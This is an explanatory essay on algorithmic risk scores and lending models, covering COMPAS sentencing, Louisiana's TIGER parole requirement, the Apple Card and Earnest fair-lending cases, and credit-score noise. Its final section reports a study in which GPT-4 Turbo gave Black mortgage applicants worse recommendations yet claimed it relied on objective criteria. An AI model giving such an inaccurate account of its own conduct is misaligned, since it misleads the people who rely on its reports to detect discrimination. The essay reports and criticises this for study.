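Wisconsin's highest court considered the secrecy of COMPAS in the same month, in the case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS report in his file rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five of supervision.

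Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score with a secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that the software should not have taken his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), holding that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing as long as the score does not determine the outcome. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but he said this only after Loomis challenged the sentence, and nobody can test such a statement.

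Northpointe originally designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. In Loomis's case, the prosecutor used the scores to argue for a tougher sentence, even though the report on Loomis included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's main condition, quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), was that any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings. According to the legal technology company CloudNine, the warnings must tell judges that the weights are secret and that no one had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population. This gives judges reason to distrust the score, but no way to work out how much. The court could have heard more about the software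 from its maker, Northpointe, but it refused to accept the company's brief, over the dissent of Justice Shirley Abrahamson. The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views and then declined to take the case, as the law blog Written Description (2017) reported.

Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argues that courts should never let companies withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants. She favours protective orders, already used in civil courts, which let the other side's lawyers and experts see the secret but forbid them to pass it on. Companies reply that leaks could ruin them. Wexler points to STRmix, a DNA analysis program whose maker gives defendants access to the code on these terms and claims more than half of the American market. If Rodríguez had been given the weights used in his risk score, he could probably have calculated it himself, as he had earned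 110 college credits in prison.

### How TIGER became a condition of parole

Louisiana's tool is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a federal grant of $1.75 million. They wanted to find the prisoners most likely to return to prison and give them addiction counselling, therapy and job training, so at that stage a high score could get a prisoner more help. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency, describes a 2017 grant meant to fund such help for 1,000 people at moderate to high risk.

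One of TIGER's creators told ProPublica and its partner Verite News in 2025 that nobody had meant it as a punitive tool to keep people in prison. But the developers had accepted its use in parole decisions long before. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create TIGER, used a low score to help Andrew Hundley win parole in 2016, 19 years after his sentencing for a murder he committed as a teenager. Officials began using the scores generally in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) promoted TIGER as a guide to who should and should not get out. For people like Hundley, low scores supported release.

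In 2024 they became a requirement. Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican and former sheriff's deputy, had campaigned against early release and called a special session of the legislature on crime. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) prints the old rules alongside the new ones. Under the old rules, a low-risk rating was one of the conditions for parole by majority vote, and a prisoner without it could still get parole if the panel was unanimous. Since 1 August 2024 the panel must be unanimous in every case and the prisoner must also meet five conditions, which the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) lists:

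- no major disciplinary offence in the past 36 months (previously 12)
- 100 hours of pre-release programming, if the prison offers it
- substance abuse treatment, where applicable
- a literacy, adult education or job skills course, or a high school equivalency certificate
- a low-risk rating from a "validated" instrument approved by the head of the corrections department

The rating is one of the conditions for parole, although some reports have suggested it is the only one. It is also the condition a prisoner can do least about. The law restricts who can be granted parole and does not mention cancelling hearings, but the state cancels them for prisoners whose ratings rule them out because a panel could not release them anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude large numbers of prisoners automatically. The Louisiana Legislature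 also abolished parole, with a few exceptions, for crimes committed from 1 August 2024, so the rule on scores mostly affects people who were already in prison.

Using a score for a new purpose changes how much harm its errors do. When TIGER assigned people to counselling, a person wrongly rated moderate might sit through classes he did not need. Even that can do harm. Rhett Covington, a corrections official, told LSU that too much supervision pulls low-risk people away from their jobs. Under the new law, the same error can keep him in prison for years longer. Suppose that failing to help someone who needs it is nine times as bad as giving someone an unnecessary course. By the formula used for Ines's loan, the prison should then offer the course to anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of reoffending. If keeping a safe person in prison is as bad as releasing a dangerous one, the threshold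 for parole should be 50 percent. These weights are invented, but a threshold chosen for one purpose is unlikely to suit the other. The legislature set no threshold of its own and relied on the instrument's definition of "low-risk".

### Calvin Alexander's score

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who used a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences when the law changed. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, scheduled for September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

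The inputs ProPublica lists include the crimes a person committed, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier loss of parole, which counts heavily. Alexander had once violated his parole from a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. The score does not include anything a prisoner has done in prison to rehabilitate himself, and officials told Alexander that he could do nothing to change his score.

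A parole board has to judge whether someone has changed since the crime. Old facts can predict behaviour quite well, but two men with the same past get the same score whatever they have done since. Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander, a similar criminal history and two earlier parole revocations. He got a hearing in 2021, where the warden praised his work on his addictions and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

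Allen's success does not prove that the score was wrong. If 40 out of 100 people with his rating reoffend, he may have been one of the 60 who do not. The hearing gave the board a chance to look for people like him, using information the score leaves out.

### What is known about TIGER's accuracy

The law requires a validated instrument. LSU reported that TIGER was at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the 13-question tool it replaced. The developers had 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who led the work with Nordyke, called 62 percent "about a coin flip" and said the old tool showed only that every person had about an even chance of committing another crime. But a tool that is right 62 percent of the time can still assign people very different risks.

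Still, 80 percent accuracy would be a good result. LSU estimated that 42 to 47 percent of parolees return to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody returns would be right only 53 to 58 percent of the time. COMPAS was right about 66 percent of the time in Broward County, though over two years and with new arrests as the outcome. But the 80 percent is the developers' own figure, and LSU gave no false positive rate, so we can't tell how many people rated moderate or high would have stayed out of prison.

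For newer versions of the tool, the team described ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. This catches a model that has merely memorised its data, but all ten parts come from the same records. The 2017 federal grant was supposed to include a rigorous independent evaluation of TIGER's predictions, but none appears to be public.

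Another problem is that the developers counted any return to prison as failure, although someone who goes back for drug possession has done much less harm than someone who goes back for an assault. Nordyke told LSU that, in the 15 years of data, nobody released after a second-degree murder conviction had returned to prison. A score built to predict any return can therefore accurately rate a murderer as low risk and a drug user as moderate risk. In 2021 the LSU team was still working on separate predictions for drug, property and violent offences.

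### How much of the fall in paroles the score explains

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had a moderate or high risk rating in 2025, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score. The number of people paroled fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect.

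TIGER accounts for only part of the fall. If half of the roughly 16 hearings cancelled each month had ended in parole, roughly the rate before Landry took office, there would have been eight more paroles a month, just under a third of the drop. This estimate is rough. It leaves out people who never got a hearing date because of their score, and people with moderate ratings might have won parole less often than others.

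Figures for a longer period, which ProPublica and Verite News published in January 2026, point the same way.

| | Two years before Landry took office | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

People who still get a hearing win parole about half as often as before, and a rule that keeps others out of hearings does not explain that drop. At the old success rate, the 714 hearings would have led to about 343 paroles, 158 more than the board granted. The rate fell partly because one member's vote can now block parole. Tyrone Charles was denied this way in July 2025, after serving three decades of a 50-year sentence for armed robbery. Landry has also appointed five of the seven board members, and two of his appointees vote for release in only about 21 percent of cases.

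The drop in hearings also has several causes. Prisoners now need a clean record for three years instead of one. Those convicted of violent or sexual crimes must generally wait five years after a refusal before applying again. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says a 2017 reform had already released many eligible nonviolent prisoners, so the pool was shrinking before Landry took office. Landry's first two years also include about seven months before the new rules applied. The score clearly accounts for some of the decline, but the published figures don't show how much.

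### The arguments over the law

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica countered that the number of cases heard had fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. That drop is weaker evidence against his claim than it seems, because it leaves out the cases still waiting to be heard. But even a long queue would only justify hearing low-risk prisoners first, not refusing to hear the others at all.

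Landry objected to early release on safety grounds and because he considers it an insult to victims. He said that people released early "come back into the system again and again". The corrections department's figures don't support singling out parole. Over five years, 22.2 percent of people released on parole reoffended, compared with 40.3 percent of those released at the end of their sentences. Parole itself may not have caused the difference, since boards try to pick the safer prisoners, but if their selection explains it, the boards were already doing what the legislature wanted the score to do.

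Critics expect the rule to harm Black prisoners most. They make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prison population, more than double their share of its residents. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, objects to two inputs. People from poor neighbourhoods have had fewer chances to build a work history, and police arrest Black people for using illegal drugs more often than white people, though both groups use them at about the same rate. Arrests posed the same problem in Broward County, but here the biased record is an input as well as a possible flaw in the outcome. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody appears to have published TIGER's error rates by race.

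Louisiana's rule may also violate the US Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, which include those that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago Law School argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so a score that takes it away and that no good behaviour can lower appears to increase the punishment. Clarke, in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*, reports that the federal appeals court covering Louisiana held that Texas might have broken this ban by requiring a two-thirds vote of the whole board for a prisoner whose crime came before the requirement took effect. Louisiana's rule looks harsher, since no number of votes can overcome a moderate rating. The state could answer that parole was always at the board's discretion. No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk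 requirement itself, and prisoners have few ways to challenge it. According to a summary of Louisiana law in papers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), a prisoner cannot appeal a parole board's decision unless the board revoked his parole without a hearing.

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) left the low-risk score requirement in place but set up a separate panel that could parole prisoners for deportation without such a score. In August 2025 the panel released nine men in hearings of a few minutes each, ProPublica and Verite News reported. Only one of them was eligible for ordinary parole. Abbott said this kind of parole is fundamentally different from release into the community. That is a fair point about risk within Louisiana, although a local prosecutor worried that some of the men might return.

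By May 2026, Louisiana's prison population had grown by about 8 percent since Landry took office. ProPublica's *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* cited the rule on risk scores as one reason paroles were at a 20-year low.

Other states are making different choices. California disclosed its parole risk tool in 2026, which could help prisoners in Rodríguez's position if they can also get errors corrected. Michigan's pilot, which starts in December 2026, covers prisoner placement, not parole decisions. That is much closer to the use Northpointe intended for COMPAS.

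## The Apple Card complaints and what the regulator found

In November 2019 a wealthy married couple compared their credit limits on the new Apple Card and found a difference. Like Rodríguez, they could not get anyone to explain the result. Their complaint became one of the best-known examples of a biased algorithm, although the regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination.

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched the Apple Card that August. Customers applied on their iPhones and could start spending within minutes. Goldman set the credit policy and made the lending decisions.

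On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the programming tool Ruby on Rails, began complaining on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. He said in a tweet quoted by Silicon Republic that they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law generally treats what either spouse earns during the marriage as belonging to both. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that he got 10 times his wife's limit, even though they had no separate accounts or assets.

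In *About the Apple Card*, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote that she had held credit in the US far longer than her husband, had never paid late, had no debts and had the higher credit score. Apple Card staff told her "It's just the algorithm". After the tweets spread, a manager raised her limit to match his, again without any real explanation. She took this as a sign that rich people nearly always get their way.

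Some couples had the opposite experience. Wieczner and Morris (2019), in *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits*, reported that Wieczner's limit was $20,000 and her husband's was $7,500, although their credit scores were almost identical. Stories like these can't show which pattern was more common, and couples in which the wife had the higher limit had less reason to join a Twitter thread about sexism.

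Goldman replied that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status. David Heinemeier Hansson countered, in remarks quoted by Banking Dive, that the bank might not intend to discriminate, "but it is a gender-discrimination outcome". American lending law covers both disparate treatment, which is the deliberate use of a characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, which needs no intent.

### What the investigators did

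Within two days of the first tweet, the New York State Department of Financial Services had opened an investigation, which it describes in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Investigators read several thousand pages of records and written answers, met with both companies and interviewed customers who had complained. They also analysed Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints.

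The regulator tested for disparate treatment and found no policy that gave women lower credit limits and no sign that the bank judged women and men by different standards.

For disparate impact, they used regression analysis. The department did not publish its equation, but a typical one for credit limits is

$$\text{limit} = a + b\,(\text{woman}) + c_1(\text{credit score}) + c_2(\text{income}) + \dots + \text{error}$$

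where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The number $b$ estimates how much a woman's limit differs from that of a man with the same score, income and other listed characteristics. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that the data did not show a violation of fair lending law.

The department also found that Goldman had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model and prevent disparate impacts. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) write in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that the regression itself showed the model would not produce such impacts. That claim is too strong, because the department based this point on the bank's compliance programme.

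Finally, the department asked Goldman to explain its decision about each person who had complained. The bank named lawful factors every time, such as income, debts, missed payments and the share of available credit already in use, and the decisions appeared consistent with its policy. These explanations are weaker evidence than the regression, because two people's files nearly always differ in something, so a lender can usually find a lawful difference afterwards. Changing that factor and rerunning the model would show how much it had mattered, but the department did not report such a test.

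### One household, two credit files

Spouses who share their money are not entitled to the same credit terms, though many of the people who complained believed they were. Lenders judge each applicant on their own credit history, and the department found that the couples who complained typically had different credit scores and credit files.

Suppose Ines, the borrower with the car loan, marries Tom. They put all their money in one bank account, but the mortgage is in Tom's name alone. Ines pays for most things as an authorised user of Tom's credit card, so she can spend on it but is generally not liable for the debt. Tom's credit file shows a mortgage and several cards, all paid on time. Hers shows the car loan and one old card. Tom's card account may count in her favour, but lenders may give it less weight than an account of her own. Although the couple share their money, a lender has much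 more evidence about Tom.

The Apple Card made such differences unusually visible. It did not allow authorised users at the time, so a husband could not add his wife to his account. Each had to apply separately, and the couple could then compare their credit limits.

Spouses may also receive different credit limits because they report different incomes. The application asked for all sources of income, including a partner's, so a homemaker who entered only her own earnings would have looked much less able to repay. It is not known whether anyone in the famous cases did this.

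None of this fully explains Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's limit. A limit depends on ability to pay as well as credit score, so a higher score does not guarantee a higher limit. But a 20-fold difference is very large for two people who share all their accounts, and the department did not publish the reasons for it. The couple were probably not among the 400,000 applicants in the regression, since New York is not a community property state.

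### What the comparison could detect

A hypothetical example shows what this kind of regression measures. A lender gives $12,000 to anyone with a long credit file and $4,000 to anyone with a short one.

| | Long file | Short file | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 80 | 20 | $10,400 |
| 100 women | 50 | 50 | $8,000 |

Women's limits are $2,400 lower on average, but women and men with similar files get the same limit, so a regression that includes the length of the file shows no difference. The law permits differences that reflect creditworthiness, so a lender with these figures could pass a fair lending test. The department published only its conclusion about similar applicants, not the average Apple Card limits or approval rates for women and men.

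The regulator's finding is still strong evidence that Goldman did not treat women worse than similar men. If the bank had secretly used applicants' sex to set limits, or if staff had marked women down by hand, women would have received lower limits than men with similar records. With nearly 400,000 applicants, even a small gap of this kind should have been detectable. Women may have had lower limits on average, but it is very unlikely that the bank routinely gave them a tenth or a twentieth of what it gave similar men.

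The department did not list the characteristics the investigators included, so it is unclear how much more the finding rules out. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model ignores sex, a regression that adjusts for everything the model uses will correctly find no effect of sex. That result confirms that the lender did not use sex, but not that the model is fair to women. A regression that adjusts for only a few standard characteristics is harder for the lender to pass, because it can also detect other inputs that stand in for sex.

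Neither version can detect inequality in the characteristics themselves. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, American lenders typically required a woman to have a male co-signer, even if she worked full time. If couples still tend to put mortgages in the husband's name, more women will have short credit files, and a regression that adjusts for file length will treat that gap as an ordinary difference in creditworthiness. The department acknowledged that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward even when a lender considers only financial facts.

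How credit bureaus get their information can add to the inequality. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans, do not usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit files. A borrower can therefore damage her record with such a loan but rarely improve it. Chien and colleagues warn that the effects spread when landlords, insurers and employers use the same scores.

Goldman tried to help people with little or no credit history. For some months it let some of them share their record of buying Apple devices, and it offered up to $2,500 in credit to those it approved. It then ended the programme because the extra data did not make its predictions more accurate.

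A model can also misestimate the risk of people with short files. Suppose that 8 percent of the 20 men with short files in the table would default, but only 4 percent of the 50 women. A model that uses the file but not the person's sex will estimate the risk at about 5.1 percent for all of them, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. They all still get $4,000, so a regression on limits would not detect the error. In the terms used for COMPAS, the score is poorly calibrated by sex, and detecting this requires repayment records. Coots and colleagues found a slight error in this direction when they rebuilt another lender's model using about 80,000 loans.

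The department did not report such a check. The card was only 11 weeks old when the complaints began, too new for many customers to have defaulted. By March 2021, the oldest accounts were about 19 months old, so a first check should have been possible.

### Checking for bias without knowing applicants' sex

Goldman replied that it did not know applicants' sex, but this was not a safeguard the bank had chosen. Federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask, as set out in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. An application form may ask for a title such as Ms. or Mr. only if it says that the answer is optional.

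The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate against women deliberately, but also harder to discover that its model does so by accident. In RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), the information scientist Osonde Osoba argued that leaving sex out does not make a model fair and that Goldman should have compared results by group. To compare results for men and women, Goldman would have had to find out or guess each applicant's sex.

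One way to determine applicants' sex is to infer it from their first names, as Coots and colleagues did. Wrong guesses make real gaps look smaller. If there are equal numbers of women and men and the method mislabels 10 percent of each, the group labelled "women" is one-tenth men and the group labelled "men" is one-tenth women. A true gap of $1,000 between women's and men's average credit limits would appear as $800. The department did not say how it determined applicants' sex, so outsiders cannot tell whether such errors affected its result.

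The rules allow a lender to ask applicants their sex for a "self-test" of its compliance, if it tells them that they need not answer. This can produce better data than guessing, although applicants who answer may differ from those who don't.

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used a lender's public data to simulate different legal rules. Rules that prohibit the use of sex, as in the US, substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profits. They concluded that firms should at least be able to collect data on applicants' sex to measure discrimination. Lenders could misuse this data, as they did before the ban, but a bank could reduce that risk by letting its auditors see applicants' sex while keeping it out of the lending model. The simulation covers only one data set, but the case for allowing measurement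 doesn't depend on it, because nobody can compare a model's errors for women and men without some way to determine applicants' sex.

### The faults in explanation and appeals

The department did find fault with how the companies treated customers. Federal law requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses credit, but not when it grants a low limit. Goldman could explain its decisions when the regulator asked, so the model was not the "black box" that David Heinemeier Hansson had described, but his wife had received no explanation.

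Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit limit. Within days of the tweets, Goldman reviewed both couples' files, raised the two women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the waiting period for everyone, so it could evidently have reviewed limits sooner. The department thought that the bank had been unprepared for surprising results, and that pressure to meet a launch date had made matters worse.

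A separate federal case, which did not concern bias in credit limits, showed similar haste in other parts of the business. According to CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, the bank's board heard four days before the launch that the system for handling disputed transactions was "not fully ready". In 2024 the bureau fined Goldman $45 million for mishandling disputes and misleading customers about instalment plans, and ordered it to pay customers $19.8 million.

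Explanations also help people find mistakes. The department cites a 2013 study by the Federal Trade Commission in which 5 percent of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. A customer who is told that a missed payment lowered her limit can check whether she missed it, which she can't do if she is told only "It's just the algorithm."

The case is good evidence that lenders should explain their decisions and correct them quickly. It does not establish that the algorithm was biased, though writers often cite it as evidence of that. Osoba wrote about "this bias" as a fact 16 months before the department reported. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes a card that often gave husbands much higher limits than their wives, but the public evidence for this pattern is mostly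 tweets. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) includes the card in a table of discrimination incidents and covers the allegations and the start of the investigation, but not its outcome. The department did not prove the model fair either, since it reported no test of whether the model judged women's risk correctly.

Apple and Goldman have since changed some of what customers complained about. In June 2020 they started a programme that gives some rejected applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debts, and approves those who complete them. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the department's report, and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Apple now publishes the main factors in a decision, though not all of them, and lets two people co-own an account with a combined limit.

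## Lending models that judge some borrowers less well than others

New York's regulator judged Goldman's model by its results for similar applicants. The Massachusetts attorney general instead objected to particular inputs and rules in the lending process of Earnest, a student loan company. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, but denied breaking the law.

### The case against Earnest

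Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones. Its first refinancing model was a scorecard. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, people chose the variables and weights based on hypotheses about what predicts default. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell presented the case as one about AI. The settlement defines an AI model broadly enough to cover a scorecard like this one.

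The main disputed input was the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan default at each college. Until September 2017 it counted towards an applicant's score, and a higher score meant a better interest rate. The attorney general alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points for their college, which affected both approvals and loan terms. The settlement does not state the size of the difference.

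Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically turned down anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. It did this before the full application, without assessing whether the person could repay. The attorney general alleged that this created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin.

Human underwriters caused some of the alleged problems. Until 2018 they could overrule Earnest's model on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. If that is right, the target variable was partly Earnest's own past decisions, and the new model would have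 learned their inconsistencies along with any good judgement.

Rejected applicants could not rely on the reasons they received. Earnest employees who refused an application by hand chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times left out some of the educational variables that the models used. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its result. Goldman, by contrast, could explain its Apple Card decisions when the regulator asked.

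The attorney general's broadest allegation was that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received a certificate.

Earnest agreed to test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, to keep records of each prediction and whether the borrower later defaulted, and to use methods that make its credit models interpretable. It may no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank as an input, or refuse people automatically for lacking a green card. It must also report to the attorney general for several years. The $2.5 million went to the state, and the attorney general may spend it on consumers but does not have to.

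No court tested the evidence at trial, so the settlement does not establish that Earnest discriminated. It does show that testing a lender's current model may miss problems, since Earnest had dropped the disputed input almost eight years earlier.

### Inputs that stand in for a group

A college's default rate describes other borrowers who went there. Suppose 5 percent of borrowers from one college default and 15 percent from another. At both colleges, 4 percent of graduates with steady jobs default, as do 24 percent of those without. The overall rates differ only because 95 percent of graduates from the first college have steady jobs, against 45 percent from the second. A lender who already knows that an applicant has a steady job learns nothing more about her risk from her college. If the lender lowers her score because she went to the second college, it overestimates her risk, and if that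 college has more Black students, it makes this mistake more often with Black applicants.

Nobody outside Earnest can tell whether this happened there. The attorney general alleged that the company had no firm procedure for checking whether the variables it chose predicted default at all.

A proxy that does predict repayment is harder to deal with. One example is the surname in the Indian solar loan project, which indicated religion and caste. Gerard, Rao and colleagues describe the project in *Predictive Modeling of Customer Repayment for Sustainable Pay-As-You-Go Solar Power*. Volunteers carried it out for Simpa Networks, a company that sold solar panels to villagers in Uttar Pradesh. Customers paid a small deposit and then topped up by phone, usually for 30 days of power at a time, until they owned the system after two or three years. Few had finished paying, so the team instead predicted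 which customers would make few top-ups in the first 180 days, an early sign of trouble. They fitted a logistic regression to 2,456 customers and tested it on 1,903 later ones, using up to 172 facts derived from the application form.

On a test set of that size, the couple of percentage points of accuracy that the surname added would amount to about 40 customers. Varshney and Alemzadeh gave no figure for the loss of fairness, so the example shows the kind of trade-off but not its size. Because dropping the surname is not enough to make the model fair, they suggest also limiting how much worse its errors may be for one group than for another.

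Some of the project's other inputs would be unlawful in the US. The first variable to enter the model based only on the application form was the applicant's sex, and men were less likely to pay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex, even if that difference is real.

### Thin credit files

A lender can remove every proxy and still judge some groups less accurately, because it has less useful information about them. Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this in *How Costly is Noise?*, using the anonymised credit records of 50 million Americans. They linked the records to property data and a marketing database, and used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

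Ines's bank could not see how the applicants it refused would have behaved. Blattner and Nelson also found a way around this problem. Most people who are refused a mortgage have other debts, such as a credit card or car loan, so they checked whether each applicant, approved or not, fell at least 90 days behind on one of those within two years.

VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was less informative about minority and low-income applicants. Blattner and Nelson assessed its ranking ability with the same measure that was about 0.70 for both races with COMPAS. The score's result on this measure was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for people in the bottom quarter of incomes than for everyone else. Errors in guessing applicants' race usually make such gaps look smaller, so the true difference by race may be larger.

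One possible cause was that a single formula fits the majority best. To test this, the researchers built models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants. They tried using a separate model for each group and giving the smaller groups more weight, but neither made much difference. Letting a lender use race would therefore do little to fix this problem.

Differences in the contents of the credit files mattered more, accounting for about half of the gap. Some files showed few loans, a short history, past defaults or only one type of debt. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no default on file. Some of them may have borrowed from lenders that do not report missed payments, and some may have had less predictable lives, in which a lost job or a medical bill could cause a default that could not be predicted from a credit file.

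Blattner and Nelson then used a model of lenders' decisions to estimate the size of the random error in the scores. For this they needed to know how risky borderline applicants were. American banks lend slightly more freely just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages lending in all parts of a bank's area. The banks would otherwise have narrowly refused these extra borrowers, so the borrowers' repayments show how risky borderline applicants are. They estimated that the typical error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

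An invented example shows what an error of that size can do. Ines and her husband Tom are equally reliable, but her credit file is short and his is long. Put reliability on a scale where the average applicant is at 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Ines and Tom are both really at 65, and the bank lends to anyone it estimates to be at 60 or above. It cannot see the true value, only a reading from the credit file with a random error. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the error is 5 for Tom and 11 for Ines. If everything follows a bell curve, the bank's best estimate is

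$$\text{estimate} = 50 + \frac{10^2}{10^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{reading} - 50)$$

The fraction is 0.80 for Tom and 0.45 for Ines, so the bank gives much less weight to her file.

| | Tom (long file) | Ines (short file) |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 65 | 65 |
| Estimate if the reading is exactly right | 62.0 | 56.8 |
| Reading needed for a loan | 62.5 | 72.1 |
| Chance of getting such a reading | 69% | 26% |

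A high reading from a short credit file is more likely to be luck, so it is sensible for the bank to assume that Ines is closer to the average. But this means she has to look much better than Tom to get the same loan. If the bank refuses her, she also loses the chance to build a longer file, and the next lender will have the same difficulty judging her.

The same caution can help weak borrowers. If the bank lent to anyone above 40, an applicant really at 35 would probably get a loan if their credit file was short and be refused if it was long. Noise therefore most harms good borrowers who apply where standards are high.

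Blattner and Nelson calculated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by up to about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have accepted on ordinary business grounds. Their simulation holds the rest of the market constant, and the results may be too optimistic because more data can't make scores precise for borrowers whose lives are truly unpredictable.

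### More flexible models

Lenders are replacing scorecards with machine learning methods that can find more complicated patterns. These methods usually predict better on average, but the gains may be larger for some groups than others. Blattner and Nelson cite a 2020 warning by Andreas Fuster and colleagues that more flexible methods can reduce overall approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

For example, an old scorecard might give the same score to 100 white and 100 Black applicants, of whom 10 percent will default on average. A new model might then find a pattern that splits them into two groups of 100, one with a 5 percent risk of default and the other with a 15 percent risk. The safer group might include 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants.

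| Highest risk the lender accepts | Approved with the old scorecard | Approved with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100 white, 100 Black | 60 white, 40 Black |
| 8% | none | 60 white, 40 Black |

In both rows, the new model is more accurate and opens the same 20-point gap between the groups. In the first row, 100 people lose access to credit, while in the second, 100 people gain it and nobody loses it. The gap alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so anyone assessing a new model also needs to know who could borrow before it was introduced.

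The example assumes that the model's predictions are right for both groups, but they may be wrong for people with thin credit files. Blattner and Nelson's machine learning models used 219 variables but, like the commercial score, were still less accurate for minority and low-income applicants.

### Language models as loan officers

Unlike credit models, the large language models behind chatbots have not been fitted to repayment records. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested how these models would handle mortgage applications. They took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, varying only the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

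The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. A credit score 61 points lower reduced approvals by 4.3 points, so the racial gap was equivalent to a drop of about 120 points, though the paper's introduction gives the equivalent as 52 points. The gap was wider for applicants with weak credit. When the researchers asked the model whether it would discriminate, it answered that it relied on objective criteria. This is a good reason not to treat a model's own answer as a test for discrimination.

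They then repeated the experiment with one added sentence, "You should use no bias in making this decision". The gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points.

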